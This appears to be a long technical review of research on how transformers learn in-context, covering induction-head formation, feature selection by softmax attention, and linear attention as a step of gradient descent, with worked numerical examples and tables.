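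Singh and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the query-key match and the copying, which many earlier accounts had treated as the easy part. They model this behaviour with the three-factor product. The parts roughly correspond to α, β and γ, which is encouraging because the two groups reached them by different methods.

Clamping also showed that adding more kinds of character slowed learning of the match but not of copying, while adding more labels greatly slowed learning of copying but not of the match. In the complete network, both changes simply delayed the drop.

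One result fits the mathematical model less well. According to the equations, fixing α at a high value from the start should make β grow about 2N times faster early in training. In the experiment, however, fixing where the previous-token head attends changed little. This is weak evidence against the theory because the experiment used only two pairs, for which the predicted speedup is a factor of 4. A real previous-token head must also learn what to write, which the simplified architecture leaves out. Repeating the experiment with long lists would be a better test.

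In experiments on a network with eight second-layer heads, several became induction heads, a redundancy that is impossible in a model with one head per layer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and keeping it while removing the other seven still gave 98% accuracy. Networks with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly.

### A larger class of tasks

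The 2025 proof depends more on symmetry than on the particular task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any task in which the model must complete the last in a list of short blocks of tokens. Examples include lists of pairs and chained lookups, in which one block leads from A to B and another from B to C. The theory requires that consistently swapping tokens leaves the task unchanged and that blocks start at random positions.

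They prove that gradient descent never leaves a certain low-dimensional set of weights once it enters. Within this set, each query-key product is a weighted sum of elementary comparisons, which they call selection matrices. One tests whether two tokens are the same, and another tests whether they are usual partners, which the model can memorise from the training data. Others test whether two positions are the same or a fixed distance apart. From the second layer on, a head can apply each comparison to what earlier heads wrote as well as to the original tokens.

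For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the set has 28 dimensions: 4 for the first query-key product, 16 for the second and 8 for the output layer. The query-key product is a learned selector in one precise sense, since training sets the weights on a fixed list of comparisons. The theory's basic version treats tokens as interchangeable apart from their partners, so no comparison on the list corresponds to a feature that "January" and "April" might share.

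The theorem does not guarantee that weights outside the set will move towards it, and real networks start from random weights, which almost certainly lie outside. The weights did move towards the set in the experiments, but this has not been proved.

In the two-layer model, a fourth number, δ, becomes important alongside α, β and γ. It lets the output layer predict from memory which token usually follows the current one, for example "Turing" after "Alan". This takes only one number, so it develops first, and the induction circuit receives almost no gradient wherever the memorized prediction is already correct.

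Let r be the fraction of queries with rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and let v be the fraction of the remaining queries for which the prompt departs from the usual pairing ("Alan" followed by "Baker"). The gradient for the induction circuit is multiplied by r + (1 − r)v. If both fractions are 10%, the gradient is 19% of what it would otherwise be. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context multiplies the gradient by about b. These formulas help explain why Chan and colleagues found, in earlier experiments, that rare words and words that appear in bursts favour in-context learning.

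With three layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The starting weights determine which one forms. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting value for a weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. The researchers suggest that this weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3. If so, even in a model this small, we cannot predict which circuit will form just by checking which one starts out strongest.

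### Abruptness in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study how much data a model needs rather than how long it must train. They consider only the previous-token head, in a one-layer model that must output the preceding token at each position of a random sequence. They use Bayesian methods to calculate which attention pattern is most probable, given a number of training sequences and a preference for small weights. Two numbers describe the pattern, one for how much the head attends to all tokens evenly and one for how much it attends to the preceding token.

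With softmax attention, the probability distribution over attention patterns has two separate peaks, one at nearly even attention and one at copying. The copying peak grows as the data increase. At about 300 sequences in the paper's main example, it overtakes the other peak, and the most probable pattern jumps from nearly even attention to copying. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order phase transition, as when water boils.

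With linear attention, by contrast, the head first ignores the context, then begins to attend evenly to all of it in a rapid but continuous change, and later shifts gradually towards the preceding token. In this task, softmax both makes attention selective and makes that selectivity appear suddenly. For long sequences, softmax also needs less data for copying. The amount required grows with the sequence length L roughly as L(ln L)² for softmax and as L^1.5 for linear attention.

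Models trained with Adam matched these predictions closely, but they had the same one-layer architecture as the theory. The derivation also assumes very wide models and strong regularisation. Lavie and colleagues mention a separate analysis of a simplified two-layer linear transformer, in which the stages of learning take times proportional to L and L², as they do for γ and β in the list-of-pairs model.

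They also conclude, with implications for safety monitoring, that the first-order transition makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This does not follow for a single training run, because their result compares models trained on different amounts of data. In the list-of-pairs model, β grows throughout the plateau, so an observer who knew which weights to measure could detect the circuit forming while the loss was still flat.

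### Matching by correlation alone

In the tasks so far, the match is either an exact copy of the query or the token at the preceding position. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, use a looser relation between the query and its match. The context consists of independent Gaussian vectors e_1 to e_T. The task picks a hidden position t at random, and the query is C e_t plus noise, where C is a fixed matrix. The model must output a fixed linear function of the next vector, e_{t+1}.

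Every vector in the context comes from the same distribution, so only correlation with the query identifies the match. The natural solution scores each earlier vector e_j by e_j^T C e, where e is the query, and then reads the vector after the best match. A query-key product that computes this score has learned a relation between features, such as exact equality.

Gonon and colleagues trained models with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors, using the architectures of GPT-2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model. Whenever a model solved the task, a previous-token head and an induction head appeared as the loss dropped. In one test of generality, they froze the internal layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output maps on the handwritten characters. The model reached 90% accuracy with less than a third of the computation needed when training from scratch.

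Their theorem covers a much simpler case. It assumes exact matches and a fixed model with a perfect previous-token head and the correct value map, in which training changes only the second query-key product, W. A margin is the score of the correct match minus the score of a wrong candidate. If gradient descent brings the loss to zero and certain technical conditions hold, the direction of W approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin for a given size of W. W also keeps growing at a logarithmic rate, so softmax puts more and more of its weight on the correct match.

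This describes the end of training rather than its beginning. The other components are already in place, so no component has to be learned before another can be, and the paper lists the sharp drop in loss in deeper transformers as an open question. Some of the paper's runs also came only partway to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.95, and the paper leaves open whether they were converging slowly or toward a different direction.

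### Which predictions reached ordinary transformers

The theories simplify different things, and most of the tests used models close to those the theories describe.

| Theory | Architecture assumed | Data assumed | Training assumed | Checked more widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues (2025) | Two layers, one head each, no MLP blocks, merged query-key matrix, no value matrices | Random vectors with no preferred direction; for the N² law, also orthogonal vectors and a query from the last pair | Exact average gradient, weights starting at zero | The stripes in the weights, in an ordinary attention-only transformer |
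| Muşat and colleagues (2026) | Attention only, merged query-key matrices, fixed output-value maps | Interchangeable tokens, blocks at random positions | Exact average gradient, weights starting inside the set | Movement towards the set from random starts, in attention-only models |
| Lavie and colleagues | One layer, one head, very wide, no causal mask | Independent random tokens, with the preceding token as target | Most probable pattern given the data | Nothing beyond the one-layer model |
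| Gonon and colleagues | Two layers, with everything fixed except the second query-key product | Gaussian vectors, exact matches | Gradient descent that reaches zero loss, plus technical conditions | The circuit and the loss drop, in GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, but not the theorem |

The structure of the finished circuit therefore has better support than the laws that predict when it forms. None of these groups tested the N² law, or the order in which γ, β and α emerge, in an ordinary transformer trained on text.

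As a language model is pretrained, some of the heads that perform induction can change while the model retains the ability, which no single-head theory can represent. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked heads through the training of three models with roughly one billion parameters each. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another, and most of the heads that performed it at the end of training had appeared within roughly the first 1%. But other heads that had shown a strong induction pattern partway through training later lost it.

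## One-layer softmax models that learn which tokens and features are relevant

In a list such as A 1 B 2 A, each label is a separate token, so a transformer needs one layer to connect each label with its item and another to find the right label. If each token contains an item and its label, one layer is enough. That layer only has to learn which tokens the query should attend to, so we can track how the query-key product changes during training almost in isolation. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) did this for softmax attention in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*. Earlier proofs about training had covered only linear attention.

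### Reading the labels of matching tokens

Their prompts use a fixed set of K features, v_1 to v_K, which are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Each prompt token consists of one feature v_k and a numerical label w · v_k, where w is a random vector drawn anew for each prompt. Tokens with the same feature therefore have the same label within a prompt, but that label changes from prompt to prompt. The query has only a feature, and the model must predict its label.

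Suppose that in one prompt, red tokens have the label 3, blue tokens −1 and green tokens 2. If the query is blue, the answer is −1, which any blue token contains. The red and green labels don't help, because w has no preferred direction and the labels of different features are therefore unrelated.

The head scores a prompt token x_i by x_i^T Q x, where x is the query and Q is the query-key product. The labels do not enter the score. A fixed value map passes them on, so the output is

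ŷ = Σ_k a_k y_k,

where a_k is the total softmax weight on tokens with feature k and y_k is their label. Q starts at zero, which means that the untrained head simply returns the average of all the labels in the prompt. To answer correctly, it must put all its weight on tokens that share the query's feature.

The task Huang and colleagues describe as learning linear functions restricts the labels very little. The K vectors are orthogonal, so for any list of K labels there is some w that produces it. The trained head is best thought of as looking up an answer in a table that the prompt provides.

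### How the matching score grows

For a query with feature k, the expected squared error is

E = (1 − a_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} a_m².

The first term comes from the missing part of the correct label, and the rest from the wrong labels mixed into the average. Gradient descent raises the matching score, v_k^T Q v_k, at the rate p_k · a_k · E, averaged over prompts, where p_k is the probability that the query has feature k. None of these factors can be negative, so the matching score never falls.

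The scores for mismatched features change much more slowly. If all K features are equally common and the prompt is long, each mismatched score initially falls at 1/(K − 1) of the rate at which the matching score rises. Training therefore increases the diagonal entries of Q, written in the feature basis, and leaves the other entries close to zero.

The weight a_k appears in its own growth rate, so learning starts slowly. With 100 equally common features, and time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the equations give the following:

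| Weight on matching tokens | Additional time |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9,600 |
| 10% to 50% | 1,700 |
| 50% to 90% | 7,000 |
| 90% to 99% | 500,000 |

The last part of training takes so long because the gradient shrinks with the error, which is almost gone by then. Huang and colleagues divide training into two phases. The first lasts at most on the order of K² ln K/η steps, where η is the learning rate, and ends when the matching tokens have a substantial share of the weight. The second takes on the order of K ln(K/√ε)/(εη) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum.

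The trained head also works for a w unlike any in training, since it only copies labels, but it does not work for a new feature. If the query's vector is orthogonal to all K features, every score is zero and the head goes back to averaging the labels. Q learns a separate diagonal entry for each feature in the set, whereas the induction circuit that Muşat and colleagues analysed trains on freshly drawn vectors and learns one general test for whether two vectors are the same.

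### When one feature fills half the prompt

Training proceeds differently when some features are much more common than others. Suppose v_1 makes up half of all tokens and 99 other features share the rest. When the query has a rare feature, the untrained head puts half its weight on v_1, whose label is wrong for this query. Reducing that weight lowers the error fastest, so at first the score between the query and v_1 falls about 20 times as fast as the score between the query and tokens with the same feature rises.

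Huang and colleagues prove that learning a rare feature has four phases:

1. The score with the common feature falls to about −½ ln K, while the matching score stays near zero.
2. The two rates become comparable, and the matching score takes over and reaches ½ ln K.
3. The matching score grows quickly to about ln K, where the matching tokens get a substantial share of the weight.
4. The remaining error slowly disappears.

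With 100 features, ½ ln K is about 2.3 and ln K is about 4.6. The head thus learns which tokens to ignore before it learns which tokens to attend to. A query with the common feature skips the first three phases because half the weight starts on the right tokens. The model therefore answers common queries well long before rare ones, although it eventually answers both accurately.

### From linear to nonlinear functions

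*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) extends the analysis to labels y = f(x), where f is a nonlinear function that changes with each prompt. The features no longer need to be orthogonal, but any two must be roughly a distance Δ apart. The functions share a Lipschitz constant L, so the labels of two features can differ by at most L times the distance between them. For every feature, there must also be another whose label differs from its own by nearly this maximum, so that confusing the two produces a noticeable error.

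For queries with feature k, the matching score grows at a rate proportional to L²Δ² · a_k(1 − a_k)². Apart from the factor L²Δ², this is essentially the rate from the linear case with balanced features. The weight on matching tokens again rises quickly and then slowly approaches 1, while the mismatched scores fluctuate and gradually decline.

The length of the second stage depends on whether L is above or below a threshold of order 1/(Δδ). Here δ is how far a feature's share of the prompt may stray from its expected value. To bring the loss down to order ε², the two cases need the following numbers of steps, up to constant factors:

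- K ln(K/ε)/(ηδ²L²Δ²) if L is below the threshold.
- K ln(KLΔ/ε)/(εηδ²L²Δ²) if L is above it.

With L above the threshold there is an additional slow stage, which accounts for the extra factor of 1/ε.

Li and colleagues tested this on cosine functions with four features and 100 examples per prompt. When L was 0.1, the loss fell quickly until about epoch 40 and then steadily to near zero by epoch 250. When L was 1, the loss fell in three stages and came close to zero by epoch 200.

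The theorem shows less about nonlinearity than its title suggests. The head's output is an average of labels, so doubling every label doubles the error and quadruples the gradient, which has the same effect on Q as quadrupling the learning rate. Doubling the labels also doubles L, so at least part of L's influence comes only from the units of the labels. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the function's shape, because they used functions of the form (L/c) cos(cx) with c fixed at 0.5, where changing L only rescales the labels. Li and colleagues call their two cases flat and sharp curvature, but L is a Lipschitz constant, which measures steepness and can be large even for a straight line.

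The proof assumes that every token is exactly one of the K feature vectors, so the model never has to interpolate for a query that falls between them. Such queries would make a nonlinear function harder to learn. The paper also reports experiments with continuous inputs.

### Dilution in long prompts

Both theorems assume that every feature keeps roughly its expected share of a long prompt. If only one token matches, the weight on it depends heavily on the prompt's length. With a score of s for the match and 0 for the other n − 1 tokens, the match gets a weight of

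e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

A score of 4 gave "Paris" 96% of the weight among three tokens. Among 1,000 tokens, the same score gives it 54.6/1,053.6, or about 5%. The head then returns 5% of the correct label plus 95% of the average of the others. For a weight of 90%, e^s must equal 9 × 999 = 8,991, so the score s must be about 9.1. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required score.

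Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, use the general formula m·e^s/(m·e^s + n) for the total attention weight on m relevant tokens with score s among n others. If 100 of 1,000 tokens are relevant, a score of 4 gives them 86% of the weight. The difficulty therefore comes from the ratio of relevant to irrelevant tokens, and it doesn't arise in the convergence theorems because their prompts repeat every feature many times.

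Q is fixed after training, so a head can't raise its scores to suit a longer prompt. If a head gives a single match 90% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, the same scores would give that match only 8% among 100,000.

### The order in which attention patterns form

Training these models favours features that occur often, but it can also disfavour tokens for being frequent. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model that predicts the next token, without any labels in the prompt. In the sentences "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug", for example, the query is "the" and the model must predict the last word. "Sat" and "on" occur in both sentences, so they don't help the model choose between "mat" and "rug", but "cat" and "dog" do because each occurs with only one answer.

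Tian and colleagues prove that attention starts out even and first moves away from tokens that occur with many different answers. Among the tokens specific to one answer, it then puts more and more weight on those that occur most often with the query. It never concentrates on a single token, because the gradient for the attention scores contains the prediction error, which shrinks as the output layer improves. After a certain point the scores change only logarithmically with time, so the mixture of tokens looks frozen.

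The proof ignores token positions and assumes that sequences are very long and that the output layer learns much faster than the attention scores. Small experiments on Wikipedia text showed the same pattern. The head in this model learns from its training data that "the" should attend to "cat", and does not have to infer from the prompt which kind of token is informative.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found that a model's several attention heads all learn the same pattern at first. In their task, the next token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four positions. A fixed matrix determines each group's effect, which is strongest for the first group and weakest for the third.

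In a one-layer model with three heads, all three heads read mainly from the first group at step 60 of training. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head read from a different group. At each stage, the model's predictions resembled those of a model that had access only to the groups learned so far.

Two changes to the experiment help explain this order. When all three groups had equally strong effects, the model learned one at random and then the other two together. When the heads started with the same weights, they received the same gradients and stayed identical, so the model learned only the first group. The heads therefore need to differ at the start, as they normally do with random starting weights.

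The model also learned in fewer stages when it had less data. With 600 training sequences, it gave the third group very little weight even after it began to fit noise. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that stopping training early might therefore limit complexity. Their theory covers a simplified regression version of the task. The patterns are purely positional, so the heads learn which positions to attend to regardless of which tokens are there.

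In all of these models, a pattern forms early if it greatly reduces error on many training examples. In Huang and colleagues' task, the common feature does this when the query has that feature too. When the query has a different feature, tokens with the common feature only add error, and the head suppresses them, much as it suppresses "sat" and "on".

### Accurate predictions without sharp attention

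A head can also make up for weak attention with a strong output. In the model of Vashisht and Ramaswamy, the score for the correct answer is the product of the attention weight on relevant tokens and the strength of the output-value map. A weight of 0.2 with a strength of 25 gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 with a strength of 5.

The combination that training reaches depends on the relative learning rates of the query-key and output-value weights. Vashisht and Ramaswamy derived equations for this dependence in a one-layer model with orthogonal tokens. While the attention weight on relevant tokens is still below one, the output strength grows like ln t, and the attention score grows like (ln t)² times the ratio of the query-key learning rate to the output-value learning rate. When this ratio was 100, nearly all the attention went to the relevant tokens. When it was 0.01, attention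 stayed nearly even, although the loss still went to zero.

They then trained models on three language datasets in which people had marked the relevant words, raising only the query-key learning rate. The model for the question-answering dataset had six layers, and the other models had one.

| Task | Query-key learning rate | Test performance | Examples with most attention on relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
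| Question answering (SQuAD) | × 20 | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | × 100 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | × 30 | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |

Performance is the F1 score for question answering and accuracy for the other tasks. The small gains may come from extra tuning, since the researchers chose the multiplier on validation data and the baseline had no such setting. Attention changes far more than performance does, so two models can do a task about equally well while their attention maps give very different impressions of which words matter. Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that sharper attention may not faithfully explain a model's reasoning.

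This also matters for the convergence theorems, which fix the strength of the value map at one. With 100 equally common features and half the attention weight on matching tokens, the squared error in the look-up task is about 0.25. Doubling the strength of the value map lowers the error to about 0.01, because the correct label then has its full size and the wrong labels largely cancel. If the value map were also trained, training would push Q much less strongly toward sharp attention. Only sharp attention can remove the error completely, but a model may perform well enough long before its attention becomes sharp.

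### Inferring the relevant feature from the prompt

The heads described so far apply feature weights learned in training. Inferring from the prompt which feature matters is harder, as the earlier example with coloured shapes shows. Each object can be written as two numbers, +1 for red or −1 for blue, and +1 for a square or −1 for a circle. Both prompts contain a red square, a blue square and a red circle. Only the blue square is "no" in the colour prompt, and only the red circle is "no" in the shape prompt. The query is a blue circle, and its answer is "no" in both.

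Suppose a softmax head gives colour and shape equal weight in Q. The query's scores are −2 with the red square and 0 with each of the other two objects. Those two have opposite labels, which cancel, so the output is 0.06 in both prompts, a slight lean towards "yes". Giving colour more weight corrects the output for the colour prompt but increases the error for the shape prompt.

Multiplying each object's vector by its label (+1 for "yes" and −1 for "no") and adding the results gives (3, −1) in the colour prompt and (−1, 3) in the shape prompt, so the relevant feature has the largest entry in each case. The dot product with the query, (−1, −1), is −2 both times, which means "no". Linear attention computes this dot product when its query-key product is the identity matrix, since it can regroup the sum over tokens. The same sum is central to how linear attention performs regression. The model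 infers which feature is relevant through the sum over labelled tokens, while the query-key product stays fixed.

Theorists study a more general version called a single-index model. The label is y = g(w · x), where g is a nonlinear function and w is a direction that changes with each prompt. The relevant feature is w, which need not have appeared in training.

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare two ways to solve this with one layer of linear attention. One model applies attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned nonlinear function. It can estimate w from the label-weighted sum, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to d, the number of input dimensions. The other model applies a fixed set of nonlinear functions to each input before attention. It needs on the order of d^k examples to learn the degree-k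 polynomial part of g. For a cubic part in 100 dimensions, the first model needs roughly 100 examples and the second roughly 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

Gu and colleagues prove these rates in the limit of abundant and varied training data. Their other predictions rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but these predictions closely matched the simulations. When there were few training tasks, the model with fixed functions could make smaller errors on them.

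The label-weighted sum fails if g(z) is uncorrelated with z. For example, if g(z) = z³ − 3z and the inputs are Gaussian, the average of y · x is zero and gives no information about w. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with softmax attention, pretrained by a gradient-based method, can still extract w from the prompt. It needs fewer examples than any method with a fixed set of functions.

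It also needs fewer than a known lower bound for methods that use only correlations between the label and functions of the input. Nishikawa and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which here transforms the labels nonlinearly as well as sharpening the choice of tokens. The transformation helps in the cubic example because y does not correlate with any quadratic function of the inputs, but y² does, and that correlation reveals w.

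Two related papers show how much of the inference can take place outside attention. In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024), every w comes from the same small subspace, which an MLP block learns in pretraining. Pretraining thus narrows down which features could be relevant, and attention mainly approximates the function g. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) points out that the theorem of Nishikawa and colleagues does not guarantee that the error vanishes as the prompt grows. It proves such a guarantee for its own method, which fine-tunes an MLP block on each new prompt. Because this changes the weights, the method is not in-context learning in the strict sense.

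### Building features instead of selecting them

Attention can also compute features that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) design a transformer that fits a polynomial to the examples in its prompt. Each token starts with a single number x, its label, a code for its position and empty space.

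1. The first layers multiply entries of the tokens to fill the empty space with x², x³ and higher powers. A token with x = 3 would then also contain 9 and 27.
2. A final layer of linear attention treats the powers as features and approximates the least-squares fit to the labels, evaluated at the query.

The first layers use ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and uses the rest directly as weights. The query-key product is bilinear, so it can multiply two numbers. The position codes determine which entries interact, and ReLU removes the unwanted interactions. The layers still have to select entries by position, but they use the score for arithmetic. The same approach can produce splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, and it represents both kinds of feature exactly.

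Hsu and colleagues choose these weights by hand. They also derive error bounds for the network that best fits the training data within a certain class, but they do not prove that gradient descent finds this network. Their result therefore shows what attention can represent. Huang and colleagues study a simpler model, but they show what it learns.

An ordinary transformer may not need attention for this job. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, assign the nonlinear features to the MLP blocks. In their analysis, the dimensions of a single block limit which functions it can represent, and a deep network overcomes this by spreading the computation over many blocks. They call MLP blocks a crucial and scalable way for transformers to represent nonlinear functions in context. Both constructions are possible, so only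 measurements can show which one trained models use.

### Does self-attention descend from feature selection?

Viewing attention as a learned selector of features also suggests a connection with feature selection, the older statistical problem of choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. Roffo (2025) argues in *The Origin of Self-Attention* that self-attention is a special case of Infinite Feature Selection, a method he and his colleagues introduced for this problem in 2015.

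The method starts with a matrix A, in which A_ij measures how strongly features i and j are related, for example through their correlation. It then adds up the connections along paths of every length:

S = αA + α²A² + α³A³ + … = (I − αA)⁻¹ − I,

where α is small enough for the sum to converge. Features with high totals in S rank highest. If we keep only direct connections, a feature's score is the sum of its row in A. With affinities of 0.6 between features 1 and 2, 0.4 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3, the scores are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, so feature 1 comes first.

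Roffo compares attention to Infinite Feature Selection because both use a matrix of pairwise scores, though attention uses only direct connections within one layer. But softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, so ranking tokens by their row sums would give them all the same score. An attention head instead uses its weights to mix the values of tokens, and it computes new weights for every prompt. Infinite Feature Selection produces one ranking for a whole dataset, a difference that Roffo acknowledges.

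Roffo's matrix also differs from an attention map in that its rows and columns represent features rather than tokens. The closer counterpart in a transformer is the table of weights on feature pairs in the query-key product, which also stays fixed after training. Researchers have since examined such pairs in language models. Unlike correlations, these weights are trained to reduce prediction error and need not be symmetric. An induction head depends on this asymmetry because it pairs "this token is A" at one position with "the previous token was A" at another.

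Roffo does not claim that his method introduced self-attention in its modern form, but he writes that neural self-attention "later adopted" the method's mathematical structure. A shared formula and an earlier date don't show that this happened. His own timeline includes PageRank, which ranked web pages with a pairwise matrix and paths of many steps well before 2015, and fast weight controllers from the early 1990s, which he describes as groundwork for keys and values. It also places attention for machine translation in 2015, the same year as his method. If mathematical resemblance were enough, several older methods would have at least as good a claim to be the ancestor of self-attention.

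## Linear regression in the prompt: attention as a step of gradient descent

As with the coloured shapes, adding up a prompt's examples, each multiplied by its label, can reveal which feature decides the answer. In linear regression, this sum is also the first step of gradient descent on those examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used this fact to show that a layer of linear attention can perform a gradient step on the examples in its prompt. They proposed that transformers generally learn from prompts this way. Later proofs confirmed the result for one layer of linear attention trained on regression, but whether language models learn this way is still disputed.

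### One gradient step, written as attention

Each prompt in this task lists N examples, with inputs x_i and labels y_i = w · x_i. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict w · x for a query x. To solve this by gradient descent, one could start with the guess v = 0 and try to lower the loss

L(v) = (1/2N) Σ_i (v · x_i − y_i)².

A step of size η against the gradient gives v = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i, which predicts

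v · x = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention, with x_i · x as the score and y_i as the value. Von Oswald and colleagues store each example in a single token, (x_i, y_i), and the query as (x, 0). The head then needs two settings:

- The query-key product is the identity matrix on the input entries and zero on the label entry, so the score of each example is x_i · x.
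- The output-value map ignores the input, multiplies the label by η/N and writes the result into the label entry of the query.

(Their version writes the result with the opposite sign, and a final matrix reverses it.)

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, and the query is (1, 1). The vector that fits both examples is w = (2, −1), so the correct answer is 1. One gradient step of size 1 gives v = ½[2 · (1, 0) − 1 · (0, 1)] = (1, −0.5), which predicts 0.5. The attention head produces the same prediction without computing v. Both examples have a score of 1 with the query, so the head adds the labels 2 and −1 and divides by 2, which gives 0.5.

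Every example contributes to the head's output in proportion to its score, which may be negative. The head doesn't require a match, and neither example here matches the query. It therefore doesn't select positions the way an induction head does.

### More layers, more steps

A second gradient step depends on the error left by the first. In the construction, the layer therefore updates the example tokens as well as the query, subtracting the first step's prediction from each label. The labels 2 and −1 become 1 and −0.5. Each layer halves the remaining error, so a second layer with the same weights adds half of 1 − 0.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 0.75, and a third brings it to 0.875.

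To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, drawing new tasks at every training step. The layer's predictions nearly matched those of one gradient descent step of well-chosen size. Both also failed in similar ways when the researchers scaled the inputs beyond the training range.

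Different algorithms can produce similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. They first corrected for scale, which doesn't affect the layer's output if, for example, the query-key product is doubled and the output-value map is halved. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers. This is strong evidence that training a single layer produces the constructed weights, up to scale.

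Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γXX^T, where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a small number. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so later steps make progress more evenly across directions. Matching a five-layer model required tuning a step size and a γ for every layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging that model's weights with constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence that deeper models use GD++ comes mostly from their predictions.

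Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a linear transformer with L layers and suitably restricted weights performs exactly L gradient steps, each rescaled by a matrix. They also find weights of this kind at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. A three-layer model in their experiments had the predicted structure, but neither result proves that training must end at such weights.

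All of these models receive each input and its label in one token, which a language model normally doesn't. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer model on prompts in which inputs and labels alternate. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token but not to the others. The trained model performed like one step of gradient descent, not two, which makes sense if the first layer joins inputs with labels and only the second does regression. The researchers could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

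They suggest that induction heads may be a special case of the same process. Both circuits begin with a layer that combines neighbouring tokens, but the induction head in the second layer concentrates on a match, whereas the regression head adds up all the examples.

### The matrix that training finds

The query-key product in the construction is the identity matrix, which treats all input directions alike. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this choice is optimal when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The best single layer of linear attention then takes one plain gradient step, and the paper gives a formula for the best step size. With ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, it is about 0.48.

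Features in real data usually vary by different amounts. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr Λ the sum of their variances. Ahn and colleagues, and independently Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found that the best query-key product on the input entries is

A = [(1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I]⁻¹,

up to a scale factor that the output-value map can absorb. The model predicts x^T A (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i, which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that each direction gets its own step size. Ahn and colleagues prove that no other weights have a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches these weights from suitable random starting points.

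To see where the formula comes from, take uncorrelated features and consider feature j, with variance λ_j and coefficient w_j. The corresponding entry of (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i is λ_j w_j on average, so multiplying by 1/λ_j would recover the coefficient. But the entry also has sampling noise, mostly because the labels contain the contributions of all the other features. If the coefficients are random with variance 1, the variance of this noise is (λ_j tr Λ + λ_j²)/N. Multiplying the entry by a_j gives an estimate of w_j with an average squared error of

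(a_j λ_j − 1)² + a_j² (λ_j tr Λ + λ_j²)/N.

The first term falls as a_j approaches 1/λ_j, while the second grows with a_j. The total is smallest at a_j = 1/[(1 + 1/N)λ_j + tr Λ/N], which is the diagonal entry of A.

Suppose there is a strong feature with variance 1 and a weak feature with variance 0.01. The formula gives these results for pretraining prompts of different lengths:

| Examples per pretraining prompt | Weight on strong feature | Weight on weak feature | Strong coefficient recovered | Weak coefficient recovered |
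|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8.9 | 83% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 49.5 | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 90.7 | 99.8% | 91% |

With ten examples, the model makes little use of the weak feature. If the feature's coefficient is 1, the feature contributes 0.01 to the sum on average, so recovering the whole coefficient would take a weight of 100. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which that weight would turn into an error of about 3. Leaving the feature out adds little error because it accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the labels.

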